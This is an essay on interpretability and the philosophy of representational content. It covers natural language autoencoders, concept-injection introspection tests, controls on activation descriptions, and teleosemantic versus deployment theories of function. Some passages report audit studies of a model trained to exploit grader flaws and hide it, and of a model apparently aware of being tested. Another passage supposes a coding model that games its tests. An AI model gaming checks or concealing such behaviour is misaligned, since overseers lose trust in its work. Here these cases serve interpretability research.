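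Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Without the training data, auditors using the autoencoder could still identify this training as the cause of the model's behavior, but those using sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably.

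The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than details, and that claims that recur at several tokens are more often true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, much as a shelf number identifies a book without describing its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false claim on a related topic worsened it more than deleting an irrelevant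 one. A false claim can therefore improve the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training scores each description against a single activation and doesn't require it to rule out other accounts of that activation.

There is better evidence that the descriptions depend on more than the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four base models, each with three versions that hid a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The verbaliser was trained only on the base model, yet its descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Text inversion would have produced the same answer for all three versions of a model, because they received the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026)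 subtracted the original model's activations from those of the version with a secret and had a verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or a book's period, from either the text or descriptions of its own activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost every one of 32 phrasings. But Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen's activations contained but Qwen couldn't report, though a more capable model could have found it in the text.

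Knowing what an activation contains may not explain what the target model does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". They then asked another language model to predict the effects of such edits from a transcript. None of the interpretability tools they tried (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but identified the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

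### Concepts injected into a model's own activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations and then ask the model about them. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a test in which researchers add a direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. They know the right answer because they chose the concept.

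Lindsey points out that naming the injected concept is less surprising than reporting that something was injected. Adding a direction for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects the injection. To report the injection correctly, the model has to respond to the difference between its activations and those the context would normally produce. Lindsey suggests that some part of the network may detect such anomalies.

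*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test with 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B. Another model classified each reply by whether it reported an injection and whether it named the right concept. At the setting that worked best, the model detected 242 of the concepts at least 32% of the time. At half that strength, it detected 10.8% of injections, and both detected the injection and named the concept in 4.6% of cases. It never reported an injection when there was none. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised these detection and naming rates to 63.8% and 24.1%, but the model then also reported an injection in 7.3% of trials without one.

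The trials without an injection are essential. Before it was trained as an assistant, the same model reported an injection in about 40% of the trials that had one and 42.3% of the trials that didn't, so its "yes" didn't indicate whether there had been an injection.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that the large open models they tested could often detect that something was unusual without reliably identifying what it was. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. The models also needed fewer tokens to report an injection than to name the injected concept correctly, and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones.

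The study of Gemma's mechanism supports this distinction. Some features in the layers soon after the injection respond to changes in many different directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers. The study also tested whether some injections simply push the model towards "yes". It took pairs of concepts that the model often noticed and injected the difference between their two directions, then the exact opposite. In 23.3% of pairs the model reported both injections, which a push along one "yes" direction can't explain alone.

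An anomaly detector of this kind carries information that something has changed, but it responds to concepts as different as bread and justice, so its response doesn't identify the concept. If a model says "I notice a thought about apples", "I notice a thought" may be an accurate report and "about apples" a guess.

### When a description is evidence

A fluent description supports a claim about content only if the reader would probably have written something else had the content been different. If *D* is the description, *C* the proposed content and *C*′ a rival, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

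*P*(*D* | *C*) / *P*(*D* | *C*′)

Suppose a reader model says "moon" at 20% of positions when the model it reads is hiding "moon", and at 1% when that model is hiding "ship". A single "moon" then favours "moon" over "ship" by a likelihood ratio of 20. If a model says "apple" after 10% of injections, whichever concept was injected, the ratio is 1, and "apple" is no evidence about the concept. The fluency of the sentence doesn't affect these ratios.

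Each of the controls changes one thing and checks whether the description changes as it should.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Give a model the input text without the activations | Whether the text is enough for the answer |
| Give the same text to targets that learned different things | Whether the reader detects a difference between the targets |
| Teach the reader facts that the target doesn't know | Whether the reader reports its own knowledge |
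| Keep the question and swap the activation | Whether the wording of the question suggests the answer |
| Include trials with no injection | Whether the model says "yes" regardless |

For the fourth control, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate answers fixed, swaps the activation and checks whether the ranking changes. A reader should also be equally good at describing every concept before anyone treats its failure to mention one as evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to put particular concepts into words even when the activation contains them.

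A reader can pass all five tests and still choose the wrong one of two contents that usually occur together. In the audit of Opus 4.6, according to some descriptions, the model thought it was being tested, though it hadn't written this. Such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. They became less common when the team made the prompts more realistic or steered the model away from awareness of testing, and more common when the team steered it towards that awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would have behaved the same way.

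Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, which can look like safety tests, and these were rarely described as evaluations. This counts against the state merely tracking alarming topics, but not against it tracking exam-like format. Real chats in which students paste old exam questions could test the format explanation. If these chats were described as evaluations as often as the benchmarks were, "exam-like format" would be the better label for the state.

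## The same network with a different history or a different use

A riding stable commissions a network to monitor a lane by camera and raise an alarm when a horse gets out. Its developers train it on labelled photographs, and one of its internal states comes to be active for horses. A railway then copies the weights and uses them to stop trains when a large animal is on the track. Separately, a faulty computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights exactly. All three networks compute the same activations for any picture, so every probe, intervention and autoencoder gives the same result for each.

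A cow at night activates the state in all three networks. For the stable this is a false alarm, but the railway wants its trains to stop for cows. Nobody uses the third network. Whether the state represents the same thing in all three depends on whether history or use helps to fix content.

### Functions and malfunctions

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives Ruth Millikan's explanation that past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, while the noise was a by-product. On this *selected-effects* theory, a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why the part exists now.

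Teleosemantics extends this account of function to representation. Suppose a pattern of brain activity makes a frog snap at flies. If the pattern helped the frog's ancestors because it carried information about flies, then carrying that information is its function, and on the standard version of the theory it therefore represents flies. When a drifting seed triggers the pattern, it malfunctions, and because its function is to carry information, the malfunction is a misrepresentation. Learning can also give a state a function because, like natural selection, it keeps what worked and changes what didn't.

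Shea asks which correlations explain how the system succeeded at the tasks that evolution or learning has stabilised. Millikan looks instead at what the consumer of the state needs. The frog's stomach benefits only if what the frog swallows is food, so on her version the state may mean *food* rather than *fly*.

Functions also explain how a state can be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that an animal may do well to have a predator detector that gives many false alarms. Suppose that fleeing from nothing costs the animal *c* and ignoring a real predator costs it *d*. If the probability of a predator is *p*, fleeing is worthwhile when

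*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *d*)

If ignoring a predator is 99 times as harmful as fleeing when there is none, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 1%. Most alarms could then be false, but the detector would still have the function of indicating predators, because the few true alarms explain why the animal has it.

### What training selected the horse state for

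The dialogue recommends that interpretability researchers find out what training optimised a state to do, as well as what the state does now. For a network, we can make this fairly precise. Let *s* be the strength of the horse state on one training picture and *L* the loss on that picture. A training step changes each weight *w* that helps to produce the state. The part of the change that is due to the state's own effect on the loss is

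Δ*w* = −η (∂*L*/∂*s*)(∂*s*/∂*w*)

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. This changes the state's strength on the same picture by roughly

Δ*s* ≈ −η (∂*L*/∂*s*) × (the sum of (∂*s*/∂*w*)² over those weights)

Because the sum can't be negative, the step strengthens the state for a picture if a stronger state would reduce the loss on that picture, and weakens it if a stronger state would increase the loss. There is a good case that a state has the function of indicating horses if training repeatedly strengthened it for horses and weakened it for cows.

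But the developers may have had no pictures of cows at night. One reader of the dialogue raised the same problem about brains, arguing that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one. The reader added that the response to this particular cow is a side effect of earlier successes, as is the response to any horse the person has never seen.

A defender of selected effects can reply by analogy with the heart, whose thumping accompanied its pumping but did nothing to keep animals alive. Similarly, the network's response to cows at night accompanied its response to horses but did nothing to reduce the loss, because the data contained no cows at night. This reply excludes *horse or cow at night* but not *animal with a horse's outline*, since every horse in the photographs had that outline and detecting it reduced the loss just as much.

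The reader suggested looking at future selection instead. On this view, if a friend points out the cow's horns and the person's horse state stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response was an error because selection was going to remove it. Applied to networks, this oddly implies that a network nobody ever retrains could not make errors. It also implies that if the developers retrain one copy on cows at night next month and delete another, tonight's activation is an error in the first copy but not in the second.

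Another comment is that training may not put pressure on any particular part of a network. The network could recognise objects perfectly with states for odd mixtures, such as *horse or cow at night or submarine*, if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Training does act on single states, as the formula above shows, but through their effect on the loss in combination with all the others. If a second state reliably distinguishes horses from submarines, there is no training pressure to stop the first from responding to submarines. The first state's function would then be to indicate the mixture, and a researcher who called it an unreliable horse detector would be wrong about its content.

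### Whether bad predictions are enough

The reader who proposed the flashlight test would ignore a network's history and judge its horse state only by the predictions it leads to, such as what the animal will do when offered a carrot. Identical networks make identical predictions, so a researcher could find their errors without knowing the networks' histories.

This works well when a prediction and its outcome have the same form. If an image generator turns a noisy picture of a cow into a picture of a horse, we can compare the output's pixels with those of the original photograph. But the stable's network outputs only a number, and nothing in the network determines whether a high number predicts a horse or a large animal. A person's expectation of seeing a horse settles which it is only because the expectation is already about horses, and a theory of content should explain that kind of fact.

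For a language model, the outcome is the next piece of text. A model that predicts "Egypt" after "The largest pyramid is in" will often be right about the next word, because many people make that mistake. Steve, the philosopher in the dialogue, says that by its own standards such a model predicts tokens well and misrepresents nothing. Bad predictions can therefore show that a model is wrong about text, but we need some further standard to count it as wrong about pyramids.

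### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for that standard in later training. Their vector grounding problem adapts a question Stevan Harnad asked about symbols in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow definitions through a Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any word refers to. A language model has only text, which it turns into lists of numbers, and it is unclear how those numbers could refer to anything unless people interpret them.

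On one account, a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of doing so. A language model's states easily meet the first condition, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium, and a model gets its information about uranium from people in the same way.

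For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which developers train chatbots further on people's preferences between replies. Factual accuracy is often one of the criteria. If a state helps the model give accurate answers because it carries information about uranium, and training favours it for that reason, its function is to carry that information. A state with this function can still lead to a false answer, in which case it has misrepresented uranium. They limit the claim to subjects on which the fine-tuning rewarded accuracy.

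They are more tentative about pre-training, in which the model learns only to predict text. They argue that there are many more descriptions than situations. With 100 situations and 1,000 ways of describing each, a model could memorise 100,000 descriptions, or it could track the 100 situations and learn the 1,000 ways of putting them into words. The second takes far less storage, so training may favour states that track situations. They cite Othello-GPT as an example, but warn that a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, while ordinary text has neither. They conclude that pre-training might be enough in limited areas.

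Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between meaning and no meaning, since it contributes so little to what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has states with content is separate from how impressive it is, since simple animals have such states and an impressive system might not. Their reply seems right on their theory, because a short period of training can introduce a new standard of success even if it barely changes what the model can do.

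It is less clear exactly what the new standard is. People who compare replies reward the ones that seem accurate to them. On questions where they share a mistake, training favours a state for *what people believe* over a state for *true*, and where they are right, it favours both equally. The same confusion affected truth probes, but here it affects the function itself as well as the evidence for it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

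A state can also persist through fine-tuning without being selected by it, because fine-tuning never affected it. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states which help produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry relevant information. To show that fine-tuning selected such a state, developers would need evidence that it would have changed the state if the state had not carried the information.

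Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple automatic controller until those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents something like temperature. They don't claim that having content requires a mind, or that a system with content understands anything.

In SayCan, a language model breaks spoken instructions into steps and a robot carries them out. Its designers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from their theory that the model's states gained no new content from having a body. The states could have gained some if training had rewarded the model for successful actions.

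### The network assembled by chance

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact copy of him by chance. This Swampman walks, talks and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. But if content depends on history, Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing, because he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. Many people find this hard to believe and take it as an objection to teleosemantics.

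Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a Swamp LLM, an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. They accept that its states represent nothing. Nothing in its past gives it a function that would make one output a success and another a failure, so we have no basis for calling any of them correct. They follow Shea, who holds that a system with no history of selection or learning has no such functions. But on his view, it could acquire them as soon as feedback began to preserve some of its responses and change others, because those responses would then have a history.

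On this view, the response to the cow by the horse network that came from a faulty computer is at first neither right nor wrong. If someone then trains the network on a few hundred photographs and the horse state survives because it helps, the same response to the same cow becomes a mistake, even if the weights have hardly changed.

A comment on the dialogue gives an example in which history intuitively matters. A novelist who knows nothing about a real murder invents one that happens to match it in every detail. We wouldn't say that the novel is about the real murder. Swampman's thoughts, however, intuitively have content despite his lack of history, perhaps because he seems to be a person with a point of view. A horse detector built by chance is more like the novel, so it is easier to accept that the detector lacks content than that Swampman does.

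In a second case, Lucky Pre-Training, two models again have the same weights. One went through pre-training and fine-tuning, and the other reached the same weights by coincidence through pre-training alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model has whatever content pre-training alone can provide, but lacks any content the first gained from fine-tuning. A state that can misrepresent uranium in the first model might therefore represent only patterns of words in the second.

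### Functions without a history

Anyone who finds this unacceptable can define function differently. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's origin. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) similarly treats neural networks as organised systems whose parts perform functions that together produce what the network can do.

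Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, uses functions of this kind in a theory of content for neuroscience and argues that they still allow misrepresentation. A function narrows the possible contents to those that could help explain the capacity in question. The content is then the item in the environment that shares the most mutual information with the state.

Applied to networks, this theory gives the chance-built copy a content, but that content doesn't depend on the weights alone, because mutual information also depends on how often things occur. Suppose half the pictures at the stable show horses and half show an empty lane. The state then carries 1 bit of information about whether a picture shows a horse and none about whether it shows a cow. Along the railway, suppose 5% of pictures show horses, 45% show cows at night and 50% show empty track. The state is active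 in half of these pictures, and it carries about 0.05 bits about whether a picture shows a horse and 0.76 bits about whether it shows a cow. If the candidates are *horse* and *cow*, the same state means *horse* at the stable and *cow* by the railway. *Horse or cow* would score 1 bit in both places, so the theory also needs the function to exclude it.

Another difficulty with Cummins's kind of function is that a network has many capacities. The horse network can detect horses, detect large animals, and warm the room through the computer it runs on. Someone has to choose which capacity counts before we can say that any part fails.

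### Functions from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, holds that the people who use a system determine which of its capacities counts towards fixing content. Etiological functions are those that come from a causal history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meaning. The paper argues that networks are artefacts, like tools, and that the purposes of the people who make and use them are a better source of functions than training is.

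It defines deployment functions for both systems and their components. A system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component has the deployment function of doing *F* if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing *F*. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting text. If one of the chatbot's states contributes to this by carrying information about grapefruit, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

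However, nobody plans a network's internal states. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the components of such networks have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

The conference paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Because the plates help it do so, the paper holds that forming them was the minerals' function.

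The analogy shows how a purpose for the whole could give functions to parts that nobody knows about. It gives less support to the claim that these functions fix content. Resisting fracture is a physical effect that anyone can measure without knowing what the concrete is for. A state's content isn't such an effect, and the stable's and the railway's purposes suggest different contents for states with exactly the same physical effects inside the network.

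The paper's main argument is that deployment functions suit what interpretability researchers want to explain. Researchers posit representations to predict failures and make models serve people better. They usually want to know how a part contributes to the task people use the model for now, which may differ from the role training gave it. The case for deployment functions depends on this argument, because training history also meets the paper's other two requirements, that a part can malfunction and that it can misrepresent.

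But safety researchers often look for roles that differ from the intended ones. Suppose that training accidentally rewards a coding model for exploiting errors in the tests that score its programs, and that one of its states comes to track those errors. Customers use the model to write working programs, and the state doesn't contribute to that. On the deployment account, carrying information about the errors isn't the state's function, so the state doesn't represent them. On the historical account, it does represent them, and this explains why the model writes programs that pass the tests but don't work. A defender of the deployment account could still explain this behavior by saying that the state carries information about the errors and affects the output, but couldn't call the state a representation of them.

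### One network with two jobs

The stable and railway cases test these theories. Suppose the stable's developers trained the network not to respond to cows in daylight. Each theory then implies the following about the activation caused by a cow at night.

| What fixes the content | Stable's network | Railway's copy | Network assembled by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection during training | Mistake | Mistake | No content yet |
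| Present use | Mistake | Correct | No content while nobody uses it |
| Quality of predictions | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |

The copied weights keep their history, so on the historical theory the railway has a horse detector that makes a useful mistake. The railway's engineers may think this is wrong, since they would say the detector is working. If they trained the copy further on large animals, the historical theory would begin to support their description.

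If present use fixes content, a single activation can be a mistake for one user and correct for another, which is awkward. This would happen if the stable and the railway shared one camera and one computer, which sent the same alarm to both. It isn't a contradiction if content is relative to a use. The printed word "gift" means a present to an English reader and poison to a German one. But a printed word derives its meaning from the people who use it, as do the letters on a fuel gauge. On the deployment account, a network's states derive their content in much the same way, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière are looking for content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The two accounts are therefore, to some extent, answers to different questions.

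A state can also keep the same content when a network is put to two different uses. Suppose one company uses a language model to answer medical questions and another uses the same model to play patients who believe common myths, so that student doctors can practise correcting them. A state that tracks whether a claim is true may contribute to both jobs, since the model can use it to give the right answer or to choose a suitable wrong one. In that case the state means *true* in both. If the second job depends instead on a state that tracks common belief, then different states have functions in the two deployments. Developers could find out which is the case by erasing each state during each job and checking what gets worse.

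### What measurements of the network leave out

These cases support a general argument about the limits of interpretability methods.

1. If history or use helps to fix content, two networks with the same weights can have states with different contents.
2. What a measurement of a network shows depends only on the weights, the inputs and the method of measurement.
3. The same measurement therefore gives the same result for both networks.
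4. A result that would be the same whichever of two contents a state had can't establish that it has one and not the other.
5. So if history or use helps to fix content, measurements of the network alone can't establish it.

The argument doesn't apply to a version of conceptual role theory that counts only links inside the system. On that version, identical networks have identical contents, and a complete set of measurements could in principle establish what those contents are. Measurements are still useful on the historical and deployment theories, because both require the network to use the information that a state carries, and probes and interventions can test whether it does.

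Weights are also evidence about their history. If each of a million weights took one of 65,536 values at random, the chance of matching a given trained network would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 4.8 million. Anyone who finds a working horse detector can be sure that some process selected it. The more serious difficulty arises when two different histories are both quite likely.

Suppose two firms buy the same photographs, in which every large animal is a horse. One firm asks its labellers to mark horses and the other asks them to mark large animals. The labels come out the same, and so do the weights if the firms use the same software and random seed. If content depends on what the designers wanted, one network represents *horse* and the other represents *large animal*. On a selected-effects theory, the contents are probably the same, because training preserved the same responses to the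 same animals. A researcher couldn't tell from the weights what each firm asked for, and would need other evidence such as its written instructions.

The argument shows only that measurements of the network are insufficient by themselves. Developers can reply that they often also have the training data, saved copies of the weights from different stages of training, the instructions for labellers and raters, and some knowledge of how people use the model. The reply is fair, but developers who have these records may not have checked them.

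To apply the historical theory, developers would first have to find training examples that fit one of the rival contents but not the other, such as cows at night or questions that most people get wrong. They could then use saved copies of the weights to calculate whether strengthening the state would have raised or lowered the loss on those examples. If there are no such examples, the records can't show that training favoured one rival over the other. The calculation is approximate because the direction that carries the state may have changed during training.

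They would also have to check whether fine-tuning for accuracy gave the state its function. They could damage the state in two copies of the model, then continue fine-tuning one with a reward for accuracy and the other with a reward only for style. If the state recovered only in the first copy, this would be good evidence that training for accuracy selects for it. Developers would also need to compare the raters' preferences with the facts to find out whether the training rewarded truth or only what the raters believed.

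Under the deployment theory, developers would need records of what people actually do with the model, which may differ from what the company advertises. They would then have to test whether the state contributes to that task on typical inputs, and repeat the test whenever someone put the model to a new use.

Even with complete records, we might not be able to label a state in ordinary language. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states of language models could have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because the models' training is so unlike human learning. Training might have selected a state for tracking something that helps predict text but matches no human concept.

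The records of a network's training and of its use are also often held by different organizations. The stable's developers know how they trained the network but may never have heard of the railway. The railway knows what it uses the network for, but if it only downloaded the weights, it can't check whether the training data included any cows at night.

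## When one factor has to explain both content and recognition

Developers label features without checking how the network was trained or what it is used for, yet many of their labels are still accurate on new text. If training history or use helps fix what a state is about, this success is surprising, because the developers never looked at either. We should therefore ask why the labels match the content so often, as well as why a state has its content and why developers can recognise it.

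Content and recognition can have separate explanations. In a story from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a bank can tell its customer Lucie at once that her score of 550 measures her creditworthiness. To explain what makes the number mean that, the bank has to describe how programmers trained a network to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases.

Explaining a vehicle's content and people's recognition of it separately doesn't explain why the two agree. On a fuel gauge, the letters match the needle's positions because the same designers arranged both. A *common factor* is one fact that explains both why a vehicle has its content and why people recognise that content.

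### Water and jade

On the usual view, a liquid is water because it consists of H₂O molecules. Those molecules also explain why it is clear, drinkable and liquid at room temperature. People who know no chemistry can usually identify water by its appearance because what makes it water also produces the signs they rely on.

The signs by which we recognize something are reliable only while nothing else shares them. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe discuss Twin Earth, a thought experiment in which a liquid has all the surface properties of water but is a different substance, XYZ. If lakes on Earth held a mixture of H₂O and XYZ, we could no longer tell from appearance which liquid we were drinking.

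Jade is a similar case. Until the 1860s, "jade" seemed to name a single natural kind, but it now covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as Longy explains in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*. A trader could be excellent at judging what people called jade without knowing which mineral a piece was.

A feature label could name a single kind of thing, as "water" does, or more than one, as "jade" does for the minerals jadeite and nephrite. If developers find states in two models that separate simple true statements from false ones, they may call both truth features. But one could track truth and the other common belief, and the two would look the same on any statement that people generally get right. The developers' success with the label therefore wouldn't show that both states track the same kind of fact.

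### How evidence can be related to content

The evidence that developers rely on can come to agree with a state's content in several ways. Which one applies in a given case often depends on the theory of content.

| Relation | Earlier case | Common factor |
|---|---|---|
| The method measures the very fact that fixes content | If use fixes content, editing a square in Othello-GPT measures that use | The use itself |
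| The fixing fact causes the evidence | If function fixes content, the training that made BERT rely on parts of speech also explains the damage when researchers erase them | The training |
| A third fact causes both | Real geography shaped both the text Llama 2 learned from and the coordinates that researchers used to score its map | The geography |
| Recognition helps to fix content | If deployment gives states their functions, the railway's reading of the alarm helps to make it mean *large animal* | People's interpretation |
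| Chance or selection | The Golden Gate Bridge feature is famous among millions because its label fits so well | None |

The truth probes belong with the maps, because widely known facts shaped both the models' training text and the researchers' labels. Many of the readers that describe activations in words belong there too, because the input text can produce both the activation and the description, as the input-only controls showed.

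The table also shows how the fact that fixes the content can itself be the common factor, so that no additional factor is needed. This is the case when the method measures that fact, or when that fact causes the evidence, as it does with water.

### When recognition helps to fix content

On some views, the agreement needs no outside explanation because interpretation is part of what gives a state its content. The best-known source of such views is *radical interpretation*, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed in the 1970s. Lewis imagined an interpreter who must work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means. As Chalmers explains, this interpreter starts with every fact about Karl as a physical system. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour.

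Given an AI system such as a chatbot, Davidson's interpreter would see only its inputs and outputs, while Lewis's would also have its weights and activations. Chalmers therefore compares Davidson's project to behavioural interpretability and treats Lewis's as a version of the search for a system's beliefs and desires.

Radical interpretation can be read as a way of discovering contents that already exist. If interpretivism is right, the best interpretation also fixes those contents. Developers would then be applying a rough version of the standard that fixes content, so it would be unsurprising if they were often right. They could still be wrong, because an ideal interpreter has all the evidence, while a developer may have only twenty passages that activate a feature.

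Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, defend a different view for neuroscience, that actual researchers help to decide what a state is about. Their main example is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys watched flashing dots that were red or green and drifted left or right. A cue told the monkeys whether to judge the colour or the motion. Most of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of things, but the activity of the population as a whole tracked motion along one direction and colour along another, roughly at right angles.

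Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let *X* be the motion and *Y* the colour, and suppose the neurons fire at the rates

*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y*

*n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*

Neither neuron alone reveals the motion or the colour, but the pair gives both, because *n*₁ + *n*₂ = *X* and *n*₁ − *n*₂ = *Y*.

Hacohen and Vishne argue that representing is exclusive, like legal marriage. A state that represents colour represents only colour, since it would be wrong if it responded to anything else. If the same population represents both colour and motion, each content must therefore hold relative to something, just as a person could be married to one spouse under one country's laws and to a different spouse under another's. They argue that biological functions can't fill this role, because if a population has two functions, nothing in nature singles out one and sets the other aside. In their view, only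 a researcher's focus does that, so the focus helps to fix each content.

The marriage example suggests an answer. Someone can be married under French law when nobody is thinking about French law, and a state could likewise represent colour relative to one of its functions without anyone choosing that function. What we count as the vehicle also matters. Interpretability researchers usually treat each direction as a vehicle, in which case the colour direction and the motion direction have different contents. Hacohen and Vishne count the population as a single vehicle because each direction draws on many neurons.

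Even if Hacohen and Vishne are right, a researcher's focus explains only part of the agreement. They accept that a state must correspond to colour before anyone can treat it as representing colour. Deciding to study colour can't create that correspondence, so it can't explain why a label keeps working on new examples.

### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general rule for explaining agreement, published in 1956 after his death. Suppose two events *A* and *B* happen together more often than they would if they were independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, the rule says that *A* causes *B*, *B* causes *A*, or an earlier event *C* causes both. A common cause *C* has to meet four conditions:

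*P*(*A* and *B* | *C*) = *P*(*A* | *C*) × *P*(*B* | *C*)

*P*(*A* and *B* | not *C*) = *P*(*A* | not *C*) × *P*(*B* | not *C*)

*P*(*A* | *C*) > *P*(*A* | not *C*)

*P*(*B* | *C*) > *P*(*B* | not *C*)

The two equations mean that *A* and *B* are independent once we know whether *C* happened, and the inequalities mean that *C* makes each of them more likely. In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre company tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants and occasionally share bad food.

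To apply this to features, consider many patterns that a model might learn and people might have a name for. Developers can name a feature correctly only if the model has learned the pattern and people have a name for it. Suppose half of the patterns are strong regularities (such as horses, but not horses photographed on a Tuesday), which recur often and help to predict many other things. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that models learn a strong regularity with probability 0.9 and people name it with probability 0.8. For the other patterns, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2.

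If learning and naming are independent within each group, then

*P*(learned and named | strong) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

*P*(learned and named | not strong) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

*P*(learned and named) = 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37

Overall, models learn half of the patterns (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and people name half of them (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). If learning and naming were statistically independent, 25% of the patterns would be both learned and named (0.5 × 0.5). The actual figure is 37%, even though models don't learn from the names and people don't study the models.

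The probability that people have named a pattern is 0.37/0.5 = 0.74 if the model has learned it and 0.26 if it hasn't. But once we know that the pattern is a strong regularity, the probability is 0.8 whether or not the model has learned it.

About 97% (0.36/0.37) of the patterns that are both learned and named are strong regularities, and the other 3% are coincidences. The principle therefore supports a claim about why learning and naming tend to go together, but it doesn't guarantee that the common cause produced both in any particular case. With the encyclopedia's numbers for the theatre company, the actors had shared bad food on only about 88% of the nights when both were ill.

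The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains that meeting the four conditions doesn't prove that something is a common cause. There may also be more than one common cause. If learning and naming still went together among strong regularities alone, something else, such as text that the model and the labellers had both read, would have to explain the rest of the agreement.

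The third caution is that *A* and *B* have to be distinct events. If one circle on a dartboard lies inside another, a dart that lands in the inner circle has also landed in the outer one, and we don't look for a common cause of the two. Content and evidence are related in the same way when a method measures the fact that fixes content. If a state's being about square E6 consists in later layers using it in a certain way, and an edit shows that they do, the edit has revealed the fact that fixes the content, and no further cause is needed to connect the content with the evidence.

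### Agreement that comes from selection

Now suppose there is no common cause. Models still learn half of the patterns and people still name half, but independently. Out of 1,000 patterns, we would then expect these numbers.

| | With the common cause | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and named | 370 | 250 |
| Learned but not named | 130 | 250 |
| Named but not learned | 130 | 250 |
| Neither | 370 | 250 |

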